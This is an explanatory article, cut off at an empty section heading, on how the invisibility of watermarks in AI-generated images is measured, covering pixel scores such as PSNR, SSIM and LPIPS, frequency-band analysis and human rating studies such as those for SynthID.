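# Pixel and frequency measures of invisibility for watermarks in generated images

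## How invisibility is measured in pixels and in frequencies

An invisible watermark is a small, deliberate change to an image that software can read and that people should not notice. On generated images, its main purpose is to show where the picture came from. Companies can already attach a signed record of origin to an image file using the industry standard C2PA, but a screenshot, a re-encoding or an upload to a platform can remove that record. A watermark can survive these steps because it is part of the pixels. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) describes how a key inside the watermark lets anyone who holds a copy look up the lost record. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act also requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-detectable form, and since 2 December 2026 that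 duty has also covered systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026.

Neither the standard nor the Act specifies a measure of faintness for the mark or a threshold it must meet. Developers choose their own, and the choice matters because a watermark can do well on one measure and badly on another.

A post-hoc watermark is one that software adds to a finished image as a small perturbation. An initial-noise watermark goes in earlier, into the random noise from which a diffusion model (the usual kind of image generator) builds the picture. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, attribute the industry's preference for post-hoc methods to the difficulty of fitting the alternative into existing systems. The basic model of a post-hoc watermark is a sum. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, an account of a watermarking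 model from Meta, write it as

$$x_w = x + \alpha \cdot w$$

Here $x$ is the original image, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 with three per pixel for red, green and blue. A neural network, the embedder, takes the image and a message and produces the pattern $w$. The marked image is the original plus $w$ multiplied by $\alpha$, which sets the strength. From here on, "residual" means the marked image minus the original, pixel by pixel. The residual is usually so faint that *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarking methods, multiplies it by seven to make it visible in print. Some embedders also weaken it in smooth areas with a JND map, a per-pixel estimate of how large a change can be before people notice it.

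A stronger watermark is easier for software to recover but also easier to see. Souček and colleagues point out that the extremes are no watermark at all and one that anybody can see. Developers need a numerical measure of visibility so that they can balance it against recovery.

### Scores that compare the marked image with its original

The commonest such number is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR. Subtract one image from the other, square every difference and average over all $D$ values. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

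$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}},\qquad \mathrm{MSE}=\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{D}$$

The sum of the squared differences between the two images is $\|x-y\|^2$, and the mean squared error (MSE) is their average. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and a higher value means the watermarked image is closer to the original. On the usual 8-bit scale, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, PSNR is $20\log_{10}(255/e)$, where $e$ is the root-mean-square (RMS) error in grey levels. An RMS error of one grey level gives 48.1 dB, and halving every pixel difference adds about 6 dB. Gesny and Giboulot compare methods at 42 dB, which corresponds to an RMS error of about two grey levels. InvisMark, a neural watermark with a reported PSNR of about 51 dB, has an RMS error of about 0.7 grey levels. Because stored pixel values are whole numbers, this could mean that half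 of them change by one level and the rest stay the same.

PSNR depends only on the mean squared error, so very different residuals can have the same PSNR. A change of one level everywhere and a change of ten levels in one pixel out of a hundred both give 48.1 dB. The one-level change is very hard to see, but the ten-level change can be visible if the changed pixels are together in a patch of clear sky. Souček and colleagues object to the mean squared error for this reason, since people notice artifacts far more readily in smooth regions than in textured ones. Blur, the standard example of a change that PSNR understates, alters the look of a picture a great deal but the squared error rather little, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*.

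Structural similarity, SSIM, goes some way to meet the objection. It compares the two images window by window, on brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the mean brightness in each window, the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two windows. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by a number close to zero. The score for the image is the average over all windows. It normally lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means the images are identical.

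Unlike PSNR, SSIM depends on the texture of the image beneath the residual. For example, a residual that is uncorrelated with the image and has a root-mean-square error of two grey levels affects flat areas more than textured ones. With the customary $C_2$ of 58.5, the contrast and structure part of the score drops to about 0.93 in a perfectly flat window, but only to 0.998 in a window with a standard deviation of 30 levels. The original SSIM uses only brightness, so a residual confined to the colour channels leaves the score unchanged.

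LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, replaces hand-written statistics with the internal features of a neural network. Both images go through a network such as AlexNet or VGG, which its makers trained to recognise objects. At each of several layers the network produces a list of numbers, one per channel, for every position in the image. LPIPS rescales each list to unit length, multiplies each channel by a weight, takes the squared difference between the two images, averages over positions and adds up the layers:

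$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

$H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of layer $l$, $\hat y$ contains the rescaled features, and $w_l$ contains the channel weights, which are unrelated to the watermark pattern. A lower value means the two images are more alike.

The weights are fitted to a data set of 484,000 human judgments. For the main part, participants looked at a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the patch. Averaged over six test sets, people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Squared error agreed with people's choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%, while unweighted features from three object-recognition networks reached 67 to 69%. The distortions included noise, blur, compression and the output of image-processing networks.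 Most were much coarser than a watermark at 42 dB, so the advantage of network features may not carry over to faint residuals.

### Scores that need no original

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are full-reference scores, which means they cannot be computed without the unmarked image. Souček and colleagues accept that some departure from the original matters less to users of an image generator, who normally receive only the marked picture. It matters more to a professional photographer whose camera adds the mark, so for that case they want a change comparable to camera noise. Kazempourradi and colleagues use the more demanding case as their standard. Their main image score is FLIP, which estimates the differences a person would notice when flipping back and forth between the two versions.

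No-reference scores rate how good a single image looks without comparing it to an original. CLIP-IQA and aesthetic predictors are examples, both learned from data. These scores can disagree with full-reference scores about the same watermark. Abud and colleagues found that one version of HiDDeN, an early neural method, had middling PSNR and SSIM but the lowest CLIP-IQA of all the post-hoc methods they measured, about 0.73.

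The Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, compares two sets of images and no individual pair. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, devised it to evaluate image generators. They passed a set of real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception, an object-recognition network, and recorded the features of a late layer for each picture. They then treated each set of features as a bell-shaped cloud with a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $C$, and measured the distance between the clouds:

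$$d^2=\|m-m_w\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript $w$ marks the real-world set, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means the two sets are more alike.

FID is useful for initial-noise watermarks because there is no unmarked version of the same picture to compare against. Abud and colleagues rely on it and on no-reference scores for methods that act during generation. But FID is a poor guide to visibility. With METR, which marks the starting noise, they measured an FID of 27.86 for marked images and 29.68 for unmarked ones from the same generator. The marked set was closer to real photographs, but we can't tell from this whether any particular picture has a visible flaw.

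### Spatial frequency and the transforms

All of these scores start from pixels. The other way to describe a residual is by how fine or coarse its patterns are.

In an image of soft stripes whose brightness rises and falls evenly, the spatial frequency is the number of complete light-to-dark cycles per pixel. Stripes that repeat every eight pixels have a frequency of one eighth. The finest possible stripes alternate from one pixel to the next, so they repeat every two pixels and have a frequency of one half. A clear sky contains mostly low frequencies, while hair, gravel and film grain contain high ones.

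The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of such striped waves, at every frequency and every angle. For a square image of $N$ by $N$ pixels,

$$X(u,v)=\sum_{m,n}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(um+vn)/N}$$

where $u$ and $v$ count the cycles across the width and the height. Each coefficient $X(u,v)$ is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of that wave, and its angle gives the wave's position, or phase. The strengths together make up the spectrum. Nothing is lost on the way, since the inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly.

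The cosine transform works similarly but uses only cosine waves, so its coefficients are real numbers. JPEG compression applies it to blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounds the coefficients, most coarsely at high frequencies, so watermarks in very fine detail tend not to survive.

A Fourier coefficient describes a wave that runs across the entire image, so it does not show where in the image a pattern lies. The wavelet transform keeps some of that information. It splits an image into a half-size smooth version and three sets of detail coefficients (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), then splits the smooth version again in the same way. Each coefficient covers a range of frequencies and a neighbourhood in the image. Three rounds on a 1024 by 1024 pixel image leave a smooth version of about 128 by 128 and nine bands of detail.

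### Energy, bands and average spectra

The energy of an image or a residual is the sum of its squared values. Most of a natural image's energy lies at low frequencies because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and have nearly the same value. Brightness therefore changes slowly over most of the picture, and abrupt changes occur along edges, which take up few pixels. As a rule of thumb, the squared amplitude of each wave in a photograph is inversely proportional to the square of its frequency.

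Under that rule, every octave (a doubling of frequency) holds the same energy, because each octave has four times as many waves as the one below it and each wave has a quarter of the energy. An image 1024 pixels wide has nine octaves. If we ignore the corners of the frequency plane, the top octave contains three quarters of the coefficients but only one ninth of the energy. Suppose a watermark adds a residual like random noise, equally strong at every frequency, at a PSNR of 42 dB. If the image's brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, the residual is about 68 dB below the image in the lowest octave and about 20 dB below it in the highest. Real photographs depart from the rule, but they reliably have far less content to hide a residual in fine detail than in coarse detail.

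Band energy makes the comparison exact. Choose a set of frequencies $B$, for example a ring between two radii, and add up the squared strengths of the residual's transform $R$ inside it:

$$E_B=\sum_{(u,v)\in B}|R(u,v)|^2$$

Dividing the residual's energy in that band by its total energy gives the band's share. Dividing it by the image's own energy in the same band gives the comparison in the worked case above.

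A single photograph has an irregular spectrum, and a faint residual disappears in it. Averaging helps. For one marked image with residual transform $R$,

$$|X_w|^2=|X|^2+|R|^2+2\,\mathrm{Re}(\overline{X}R)$$

The last term can be positive or negative. If the residual has no systematic relation to the picture, averaging over many images shrinks that term towards zero and leaves the average spectrum of the originals plus that of the residual. Abud and colleagues plotted the average difference between the spectra of marked and original images for each post-hoc method. StegaStamp, a neural method that adds strong marks so that they survive re-photographing, left a clear ring at middle to high frequencies. DWT SVM, a classical wavelet method, left a regular lattice of peaks, similar to the grid artifacts that upsampling layers in neural networks often produce. InvisMark and Pixel Seal left almost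 no difference.

According to the benchmark, the plots are nearly empty because these methods spread their residual thinly over many frequencies. A simpler possible explanation for InvisMark is that its residual is very weak, since it had the highest PSNR of any method in the benchmark. Telling these explanations apart requires the band energies as well as the average spectrum.

### A score that works in frequency bands

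*ColorVideoVDP*, or CVVDP (Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues, 2024), is both a pixel and a frequency measure. It models human vision to predict visible differences on a given display. It requires the original image, the viewing distance, and the screen's size, resolution and brightness.

The display settings determine how pixel values convert to emitted light and how cycles per pixel convert to cycles per degree of the visual field. In the developers' viewing study, the screen showed 77 pixels per degree, so stripes that repeat every eight pixels had a frequency of 9.6 cycles per degree. From twice the distance, the same stripes have a frequency of about 19 cycles per degree, and the eye is less sensitive to them. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS give the same score at both distances.

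For a still image the model then separates brightness from two colour channels and splits each channel into frequency bands. In every band it multiplies the local contrast by the eye's sensitivity at that frequency and brightness, and computes a difference:

$$D=\frac{\left|C'_{\text{test}}-C'_{\text{ref}}\right|^{p}}{1+C_{\text{mask}}}$$

$C'$ is the contrast after that multiplication, and $p$ is a fitted constant of about 2.3. The masking term $C_{\text{mask}}$ grows with the contrast already present nearby, so the same residual counts for less on gravel than on sky. The model pools these differences over positions, bands and channels and converts the total to a scale on which 10 means identical. A drop of one point means 75% of observers notice the loss when they compare the two versions. The developers fitted the scale to people's judgments of display faults and many kinds of general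 image distortion. A score for a watermark residual therefore depends partly on how sound the vision model is, because the scale was not fitted to judgments of watermarks.

### Why the transform itself cannot cause a disagreement

PSNR counts error in pixels, and band energy counts it in frequencies. Parseval's identity connects them. For a residual $r$ with Fourier transform $R$,

$$\sum_{m,n} r(m,n)^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v}|R(u,v)|^2$$

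Total squared error is the same whether it is computed from pixels or from Fourier coefficients, apart from a fixed scale factor. An image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and the Fourier waves are another set of perpendicular axes for the same space. Total squared error is the squared distance between the original and watermarked images, and changing axes does not change that distance. The same is true of the cosine transform and of wavelets with perpendicular axes, but it is only approximately true of some other wavelets, including those in JPEG 2000.

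PSNR can therefore be computed from the spectrum alone, with the same result as from the pixels. Moving a watermark into the frequency domain cannot reduce its total error.

Two residuals with the same PSNR can distribute their energy differently across frequencies. Take two residuals on an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, both with a root-mean-square error of one grey level and so a PSNR of 48.1 dB. The first spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so every coefficient has size 1 (on a scale that removes the factor $1/N^2$). The second is a single striped wave with a peak of 1.4 grey levels, and all its energy sits in two mirror-image coefficients of size 724. In the top octave of the idealised photograph described earlier, the picture's own coefficients have a typical size of about 22, so a wave there would have coefficients more than thirty times as large as those around them.

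Any disagreement between measures must therefore come from how they weight error, how they pool it, or what they compare it with. CVVDP multiplies each band by the eye's sensitivity there, so equal energy at 5 and at 35 cycles per degree gives different scores. It pools the bands by adding fourth powers and taking the fourth root, which gives a higher score when the error is concentrated in fewer bands. For example, four bands with a difference of 1 each combine to 1.41, while one band with a difference of 2 has the same sum of squares but gives 2. A spectral test compares the residual with what normal images contain at the same frequency, and by that standard the single wave is conspicuous and the even residual much less so.

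### Where a watermark goes in and where it is measured

The domain in which a method embeds its watermark is a separate matter from the domain in which somebody evaluates it. Broken-Arrows, a classical method that Gesny and Giboulot test against neural ones, changes wavelet coefficients in a secret direction. They nevertheless set its strength in pixels. With $s$ as the raw residual and $\eta$ as the target PSNR, the marked image is

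$$x_w = x+\frac{s}{\|s\|}\sqrt{D}\;10^{-\eta/20}$$

and they apply the same rescaling, with $\eta$ at 42 dB, to the neural methods in the comparison.

Methods that don't embed in frequency coefficients also commonly leave visible traces in the spectrum. In the catalogue of Abud and colleagues, all five classical post-hoc methods embed in wavelet, cosine or Fourier coefficients, and none of the learned post-hoc methods does. Yet StegaStamp, a learned method, leaves one of the clearest rings in the spectrum. A design decision made purely in pixels can also determine which frequencies a residual contains. Pixel Seal computes its pattern at 256 by 256 pixels and enlarges it to fit the picture. On an image 1024 pixels wide, a smoothly enlarged pattern has little content above one eighth of a cycle per pixel, although multiplying it by the JND map then adds some finer detail.

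For initial-noise methods, "frequency" can refer to the starting noise rather than the finished image. Tree-Ring, the best known of these methods, writes its pattern into the Fourier transform of the starting noise. The generator then turns that noise into an image through many nonlinear steps. Parseval's identity does not hold across those steps, so a ring in the noise's spectrum need not appear as a ring in the image's spectrum.

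The measures in this section support three definitions of "invisible." Under the most common definition in watermarking papers, a watermark is invisible when the marked image stays close to the original. Under a competing definition, it is invisible when viewers do not notice it, even if the two images are numerically far apart. The strictest definition also requires that the watermark leave no trace in the frequency spectrum that software can detect.

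## The view that a watermark is invisible when the image stays close to the original

Watermarking researchers often treat image quality and closeness to the original as the same thing. *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks* (2025), for example, defines quality as the amount of distortion the watermark adds to the image, and notes that PSNR is a common measure of it.

PSNR is appealing partly because anyone who has both images can compute it almost instantly and get the same number as everyone else. It needs no volunteers and no assumptions about the screen. LPIPS scores, by comparison, depend on which network supplies the features.

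PSNR also has a simple geometric meaning. Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hide More Bits*, show that requiring a minimum PSNR of $\tau$ is the same as limiting the length of the residual:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}(x,\tilde x)\ge\tau\iff\|x-\tilde x\|_2\le\rho\sqrt{D}\;10^{-\tau/20}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the marked image, $\rho$ is the largest pixel value (255 for 8-bit images) and $D$ is the number of values in the image. The permitted images therefore fill a ball around the original. Each message must have its own marked image, so there cannot be more messages than images with whole-number pixel values inside the ball. For a mid-grey colour image of 256 by 256 pixels at 42 dB, the formula gives an upper limit of about 600,000 bits.

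Current robust methods carry a few hundred bits. Robustness accounts for some of the gap between this and the capacity a PSNR limit allows, so Petrov and colleagues removed that requirement and retrained Video Seal, a neural watermark from Meta, on a single grey image with only a PSNR limit. It could not reach 1,024 bits, while a handcrafted scheme stored 456,509. They could find this weakness because they could count the images within a PSNR limit, whereas the images in which viewers don't notice a watermark form no such simple set.

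Classical information theory gives another reason to use PSNR. If the image and the noise are both Gaussian, the number of bits a watermark can carry depends only on the power of the watermark and the power of the noise. The limit per pixel value is

$$C=\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right)$$

where $P$ is the mean squared residual and $N$ the mean squared noise. With noise of ten grey levels, raising PSNR from 42 to 48 dB cuts $C$ to about a quarter. Petrov and colleagues stress that real edits often break these assumptions, because cropping and rotation move pixels and do not simply add noise to them.

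### Three methods at equal power

The same formula shows why comparing methods at unequal PSNR can mislead. A residual at 36 dB is twice as long as one at 42 dB, and a correlation detector responds twice as strongly to it. The 36 dB method could score higher on robustness just because its mark is stronger.

Gesny and Giboulot chose PSNR in their Broken-Arrows study to make the comparison fair with respect to detectability, meaning how reliably a method's own detector finds its mark. They acknowledge that developers train modern embedders with LPIPS and JND maps. They rescaled every residual to a PSNR of 42 dB, which multiplies all frequencies by the same factor, so each method keeps its own distribution of energy across the spectrum.

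Gesny and Giboulot compared Broken-Arrows, which dates from 2008, with Video Seal and Adobe's TrustMark on 200 natural photographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Video Seal's decoder reads 256 bits and TrustMark's reads 100, whereas Broken-Arrows only detects whether its mark is present. To compare all three on the same task, they turned the neural decoders into yes-or-no detectors. They treated the decoder's raw outputs as a vector and measured its angle to the vector for the expected message. An image counted as marked if the angle was so small that an unmarked image would produce it less than once in a million times. They also used PSNR to measure how much an attacker had to damage an image to erase its mark.

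All three marks were hard to remove with ordinary processing such as compression and sharpening. Video Seal did best, though only marginally better than Broken-Arrows. When the attacker had access to the detector, Broken-Arrows was far harder to erase than either neural method. However, Video Seal held up better against some attackers who had no detector but would accept heavier damage to the picture.

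The study did not test geometric edits such as cropping and rotation, which neural methods usually handle well, or long messages, which they are mainly designed for. It also did not test the watermarks on human viewers. It found that a classical method can match neural ones at equal power, but watermarks of equal power may not be equally visible.

### A frequency-domain method judged in pixels

Developers who embed watermarks in frequency coefficients also tend to report pixel scores. *SpecGuard* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural method that places its message in the finest detail of the image. The encoder takes the diagonal detail band of the image's wavelet transform, mirrors the band at its edges so that it can work with real numbers, and applies a Fourier transform. A stack of 32 convolutional layers (banks of small learned filters) then processes the coefficients.

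The encoder then multiplies the message bits by a strength of 20 and adds them to one chosen channel, inside a circle of radius 100 around the centre of the band. One more convolutional layer blends them in, and the inverse transforms turn the result back into pixels. The decoder repeats the wavelet and Fourier steps and compares the coefficients inside the circle with a learned threshold.

All steps before the inverse transforms operate on frequency coefficients, but the training loss for invisibility is the squared pixel error between the marked image and the original. By Parseval's identity, that loss weights energy equally in every frequency band, so it limits the size of the residual but does not keep it from standing out in one part of the spectrum.

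Alam and colleagues report these scores on unedited images:

| Message length | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 42.59 dB | 0.98 |
| 128 bits | 42.89 dB | 0.99 |
| 256 bits | 40.86 dB | 0.99 |

SpecGuard has the highest PSNR at 64 and 128 bits in a comparison with ten other methods. At 256 bits, EditGuard, another neural method, is ahead by 0.04 dB. Each method ran at its own strength, so the PSNR differences reflect both design and strength. StegaStamp, at 28.5 dB for 64 bits, has a residual about five times as large as SpecGuard's.

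PSNR also depends on image size. With a 30-bit message, SpecGuard's PSNR rises from about 40.3 dB at 256 by 256 pixels to 44.7 dB at 512 by 512 and 48.1 dB at 1024 by 1024. For a residual of fixed total energy, PSNR would rise by 12 dB between the smallest and largest size, because it averages the error over sixteen times as many pixels. A PSNR quoted without an image size is therefore hard to interpret.

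As Alam and colleagues raise the watermark strength from 5 to 15, PSNR falls from 40.79 to 38.14 dB, but at 20, the setting they recommend, it rises to 42.89 dB. They do not explain this rise. A stronger mark should not leave a smaller residual unless something else also changed, perhaps because they trained a separate network for each setting.

The SpecGuard paper does not measure the residual's spectrum either. Its supplement shows pictures of the spectrum before and after marking and notes that stronger settings are easier to see there, but it gives no band energies. Some of the removal tests used classifiers trained to tell marked images from unmarked ones. The paper reports whether the watermark survived those attacks but not the classifiers' accuracy, which would have shown how easily software can spot SpecGuard.

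The supplement also misapplies Parseval's theorem to claim that embedding the message leaves the image's total energy unchanged. The theorem only equates the energy of an image with that of its own spectrum.

### Why a Fourier watermark can cost more PSNR

*Robustness and Imperceptibility Analysis of Hybrid Spatial-Frequency Domain Image Watermarking* (Anam, 2025) compares embedding in pixels with embedding in frequencies. This small study, which grew out of undergraduate thesis work, used three standard grey test images (Lena, Baboon and Peppers) of 512 by 512 pixels. Least-significant-bit (LSB) embedding, which overwrites the last binary digit of pixel values, averaged 52.06 dB. A Fourier method averaged 39.16 dB, and a hybrid that wrote the same message both ways averaged 38.39 dB.

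In any image, LSB embedding changes each pixel by at most one grey level, so its PSNR is high. Even if every pixel changed, PSNR would be 48.1 dB. Overwriting the last bit of every pixel with random bits changes about half the pixels and gives a PSNR of about 51.1 dB.

The Fourier method has no such cap. It multiplies the size of each chosen coefficient by 1.1 to write a 1 and by 0.9 to write a 0, so the change grows with the coefficient. Barni, Bartolini and colleagues (1999), in *Capacity of the watermark channel*, analysed embedding by the same proportional rule. If the chosen coefficients contribute a variance $V$ to the image and the strength is $\alpha$, Parseval's identity gives

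$$\mathrm{MSE}=\alpha^2V$$

If those coefficients account for a standard deviation of 28 grey levels, a 10% change produces an RMS error of 2.8 levels, which is a PSNR of 39.2 dB. Baboon, the most textured of the three images, had the lowest Fourier score (38.90 dB, against 39.45 dB for Lena), as expected if its coefficients in the chosen band are larger. Texture also helps hide a residual, so Baboon's lower PSNR may not mean a more visible mark.

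The Fourier mark's PSNR is lower because of the strength of the change, not the Fourier transform. Ignoring rounding, reducing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to about 0.023 would bring it to 52 dB as well, but the mark would be much easier to destroy. The hybrid has the lowest PSNR because the errors from the two marks add up. The sum of their mean squared errors gives a predicted PSNR of about 38.9 dB, slightly above the 38.39 dB that Anam reports.

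The exact figures are doubtful. Embedding the 80-bit message by changing 80 pixels by one level would leave PSNR at 83 dB or more in an image of this size. One would expect the reported 52 dB from overwriting most of the image. The Fourier figure also looks too low, since changing 80 mid-frequency coefficients by 10% in an idealised photograph should leave PSNR above 60 dB.

The robustness results have a similar problem. Anam scores recovery as the share of bits decoded correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5. After heavy JPEG compression LSB scores 0.01, which would mean that compression had inverted almost every bit. The general pattern is still credible. A last-digit mark is faint and fragile, and software can often detect it, while a 10% change to Fourier coefficients is larger and survives more.

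### PSNR as a training budget

Closeness to the original is also a training objective for watermarks. The training loss is usually a weighted sum of a loss for errors in the recovered message and a loss for distortion, such as mean squared error or LPIPS. The distortion loss keeps pushing the residual towards zero even when it is already small, and Souček and colleagues report that training can collapse if the weight is wrong.

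Developers can instead set a budget. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, train a watermark called SNW with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PSNR}}=\max\bigl(0,\;\tau(t)-\mathrm{PSNR}(x,x_w)\bigr)$$

where $\tau(t)$ is the target PSNR at training step $t$. An image 3 dB below the target adds a loss of 3, and an image at or above it adds nothing. Once the mark meets the target, this loss gives the embedder no reason to make it weaker, so the embedder can use the whole budget to carry the message.

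The PSNR target starts at 0 dB, which imposes no real limit because it permits an error as large as the full range of pixel values. It then rises to 42 dB, and by then the network has learned to write and read a signal. In the next stage, Gesny and Giboulot add a JND map and an LPIPS loss with no threshold. PSNR then controls the residual's power, while LPIPS and the map influence where that power goes.

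*Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) applies a similar idea to HiDDeN on medical images, replacing its distortion loss with a minimum PSNR. The paper argues that a PSNR threshold is easier to interpret than a weight because a high PSNR indicates strong perceptual similarity. A threshold in decibels does tell a developer more than an arbitrary weight, but it limits squared error, and it is an assumption that this limit reflects what people see.

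Gesny and Giboulot's own results show how much a fixed PSNR leaves open. They set SNW and three existing methods to 48 dB on 1,000 photographs, estimated how many bits each could reliably carry in an unedited image, and measured LPIPS:

| Method | Capacity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| SNW | 686 bits | 0.0047 |
| Pixel Seal | 241 bits | 0.0034 |
| Video Seal | 225 bits | 0.0025 |
| TrustMark | 61 bits | 0.0010 |

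SNW carries almost three times as many bits as Pixel Seal with essentially the same network architecture. The power is equal, so a stronger mark cannot explain the gain. A fixed PSNR is well suited to this kind of conclusion. But the four methods rank in the same order by capacity and by LPIPS, and SNW's LPIPS is almost five times TrustMark's. Gesny and Giboulot note that all four scores are very small and within the same order of magnitude. With only four methods, the pattern could be a coincidence. It could also mean that the methods with more capacity gain some of it through a kind of distortion that PSNR does not measure.

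## The view that a watermark is invisible when viewers do not notice it

On this view, researchers can find out whether a watermark is invisible by asking people whether they notice it. Google DeepMind has made the most detailed case for this view. Google adds its post-hoc watermark, SynthID, to all the images its models generate, and Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that it has marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

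They state the design problem in a familiar form. The detector should find the mark as reliably as possible, while the perceptual distance $d$ between the original and the marked image stays under a limit:

$$d(x, x_w)\le\epsilon$$

If $d$ is the length of the residual, this is the PSNR limit of the previous section. Gowal and colleagues argue that no formula, whether PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS or FID, can serve as $d$, and that human evaluation is the final test. Learned scores are biased towards the images they were trained on, mostly natural photographs, while people ask image generators for logos, sketches and pixel art. The DeepMind team still computes PSNR and SSIM, mainly to compare candidate models, but relies on people to judge whether a mark is invisible.

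Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025) similarly describes noticeable artifacts in marked videos that scored high on SSIM and on VMAF, a common industry measure of video quality. Meta's engineers fixed the problem by adding a post-processing step and trying different settings while crowdsourced inspectors looked at the results.

### Comparing a pair and judging one image alone

In one of its two kinds of study, run during development, DeepMind shows team members the original and the marked image side by side, in random order, and asks them to pick the marked one. They can zoom in, they have learned what the marks of particular versions look like, and the set includes pictures that earlier versions handled badly. The team aims for 50% correct, plus or minus 10 points. As the marks became fainter, it added an option to abstain.

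To see what the upper end of that range permits, suppose people really spot the mark in a share $s$ of the pairs and guess on the rest. They are then right in

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}=\frac{1+s}{2}$$

of cases, so 60% correct corresponds to spotting the mark in one pair out of five. The range also leaves room for luck. A hundred pure guesses give between 40 and 60 correct answers about 96% of the time.

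The study with outside raters is closer to ordinary use. Each rater looks for artifacts in one image, marked or unmarked, without seeing the other version. Beforehand, raters study examples of flaws caused by watermarks and by the image generator. Gowal and colleagues conclude that the watermark is invisible if the difference in artifact rates between marked and unmarked images is not statistically significant.

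They used this design to compare SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, with other post-hoc methods. Google's generator Imagen produced 1,000 images of 1536 by 1536 pixels in 25 categories. Each method received 10,000 ratings, half on marked images and half on unmarked ones. As an attention check, they included ten dummy images with obvious flaws and dropped the ratings of anyone who caught fewer than 70% of them.

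SynthID-O had the smallest increase in artifact rate, followed by Video Seal 1.0, InvisMark and Meta's Watermark Anything Model (WAM). StegaStamp had the largest. SynthID-O's detector also missed the smallest share of marks after 30 kinds of ordinary edits.

Gowal and colleagues interpret a rise of five percentage points in the rate of reported flaws as new visible artifacts in at least 5% of images. The figure is a minimum because a watermark can also hide a flaw. For example, if raters report a flaw only in the watermarked version for 7% of images and only in the unmarked version for 2%, the rate rises by five points, but 7% of the images got worse.

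The ranking comes from a company testing its own product on pictures from its own generator, with each rival set to its default strength. Image size may also have affected the ranking. SynthID-O works at 512 by 512 pixels and most of the rivals at 256 by 256, so their patterns had to be enlarged sixfold to fit these images, and SynthID-O's only threefold. Souček and colleagues warn that some artifacts nobody sees at low resolution are easy to spot at high resolution.

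What viewers notice also depends on the task. Gowal and colleagues say in a footnote that every method except SynthID does poorly when trained raters compare nearly identical pairs. A method can therefore do poorly in side-by-side comparisons even if outside raters report few added artifacts. Comparison with the original, which is central to PSNR, also affects what people notice.

### What a non-significant difference shows

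A non-significant difference in artifact rates means only that the study did not find an effect, not that there is none. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that conventional *p*-values can only count against the hypothesis of no effect, never in its favour. The result could mean that nobody sees the watermark, or that the study was too small to detect that some people do.

DeepMind's study is large, but it has limits. Suppose raters report artifacts in 20% of unmarked images, a figure chosen here for illustration. With 5,000 ratings on each side, and treating the ratings as independent, the standard error of the difference is

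$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.2\times0.8}{5000}}=0.008$$

or 0.8 percentage points. The observed difference would have to reach about 1.6 points to count as significant. If the watermark really added visible flaws to one image in a hundred, a study of this size would miss it about three times out of four. One in a hundred of ten billion images and frames is a hundred million.

The criterion is also easier to meet with a smaller study. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) describes a test in which ten participants judged whether images carried a watermark. They were right 49.83% of the time, and the paper presents this as showing that the mark is imperceptible. That score would fit 299 correct answers out of 600, for example, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 46 to 54%. A group average near 50% could also include one participant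 who can often detect the mark. If nine people guessed and the tenth was right 90% of the time, the group would score 54%.

Equivalence testing addresses the problem. The researcher first picks a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. With the usual 5% threshold, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. A smaller study makes this test harder to pass because its interval is wider.

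*TextSeal* (2026), on a text watermark from Meta, used this method. Three annotators compared each of 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, where one answer in each pair was marked. The marked answer won 643 times, the unmarked one 620 times, and the rest were ties. The difference was 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to +1.4, well inside the test's margin of 5 points. The Arabic answers alone narrowly failed the test.

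Gowal and colleagues set no such margin, though their study is large enough to support one. In the illustration above, an observed difference of zero would give an interval of about ±1.3 points, which would rule out a two-point effect. Whether two points would be acceptable is not a statistical question. For a company marking billions of images, five points would be a lenient margin.

### Pictures with little to hide a watermark

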